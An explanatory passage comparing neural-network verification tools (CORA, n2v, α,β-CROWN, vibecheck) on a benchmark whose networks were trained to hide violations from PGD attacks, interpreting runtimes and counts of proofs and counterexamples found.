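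Five tools each proved 14 properties, but the number of violations they found ranged from 0 to 45. A tool that is good at proofs is therefore not necessarily good at finding hidden violations. CORA, for example, found none on this benchmark but 898 on the others.

SuperSimple's PGD attack also found no counterexamples, as the designers intended. However, n2v, which also uses PGD, found 14 but proved no properties. Its attack may have run longer or with better settings, helped by a GPU that SuperSimple did not have.

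Ladner and colleagues do not explain how α,β-CROWN and vibecheck found so many, but α,β-CROWN's runtimes offer a clue. Among the first 25 instances, it proved each of the five true properties in less than a second and took between 20 and 113 seconds to find each of the 20 violations. The proofs were too fast for a 20-second attack to have come first, so α,β-CROWN probably computed bounds first and searched harder afterwards. Eleven of the 20 violations took between 20.1 and 21.1 seconds, which suggests a scheduled step, perhaps a stronger attack, more than a tree search, whose length varies from problem to problem.

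Vibecheck missed three of these 20 violations, the three that took α,β-CROWN longest. It was faster than α,β-CROWN on 16 of the 17 it found.

α,β-CROWN's developers had an advantage because they designed the benchmark and knew how it hides violations. Vibecheck comes from a different university, so its 39 violations are better evidence that a tool can succeed where a standard attack fails. Teams can still tune their tools to individual benchmarks, and a search tuned to violations planted near the corners of a box might do worse on others.

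The results also don't measure how often PGD misses violations in ordinary networks, because the designers trained these networks to defeat it. Tools found few violations on similar types of network in the original SoundnessBench, but the results don't measure progress since then, because the inputs grew from at most 75 coordinates to about 12,000 and nobody has reported running the 2026 tools on the original 206 instances.
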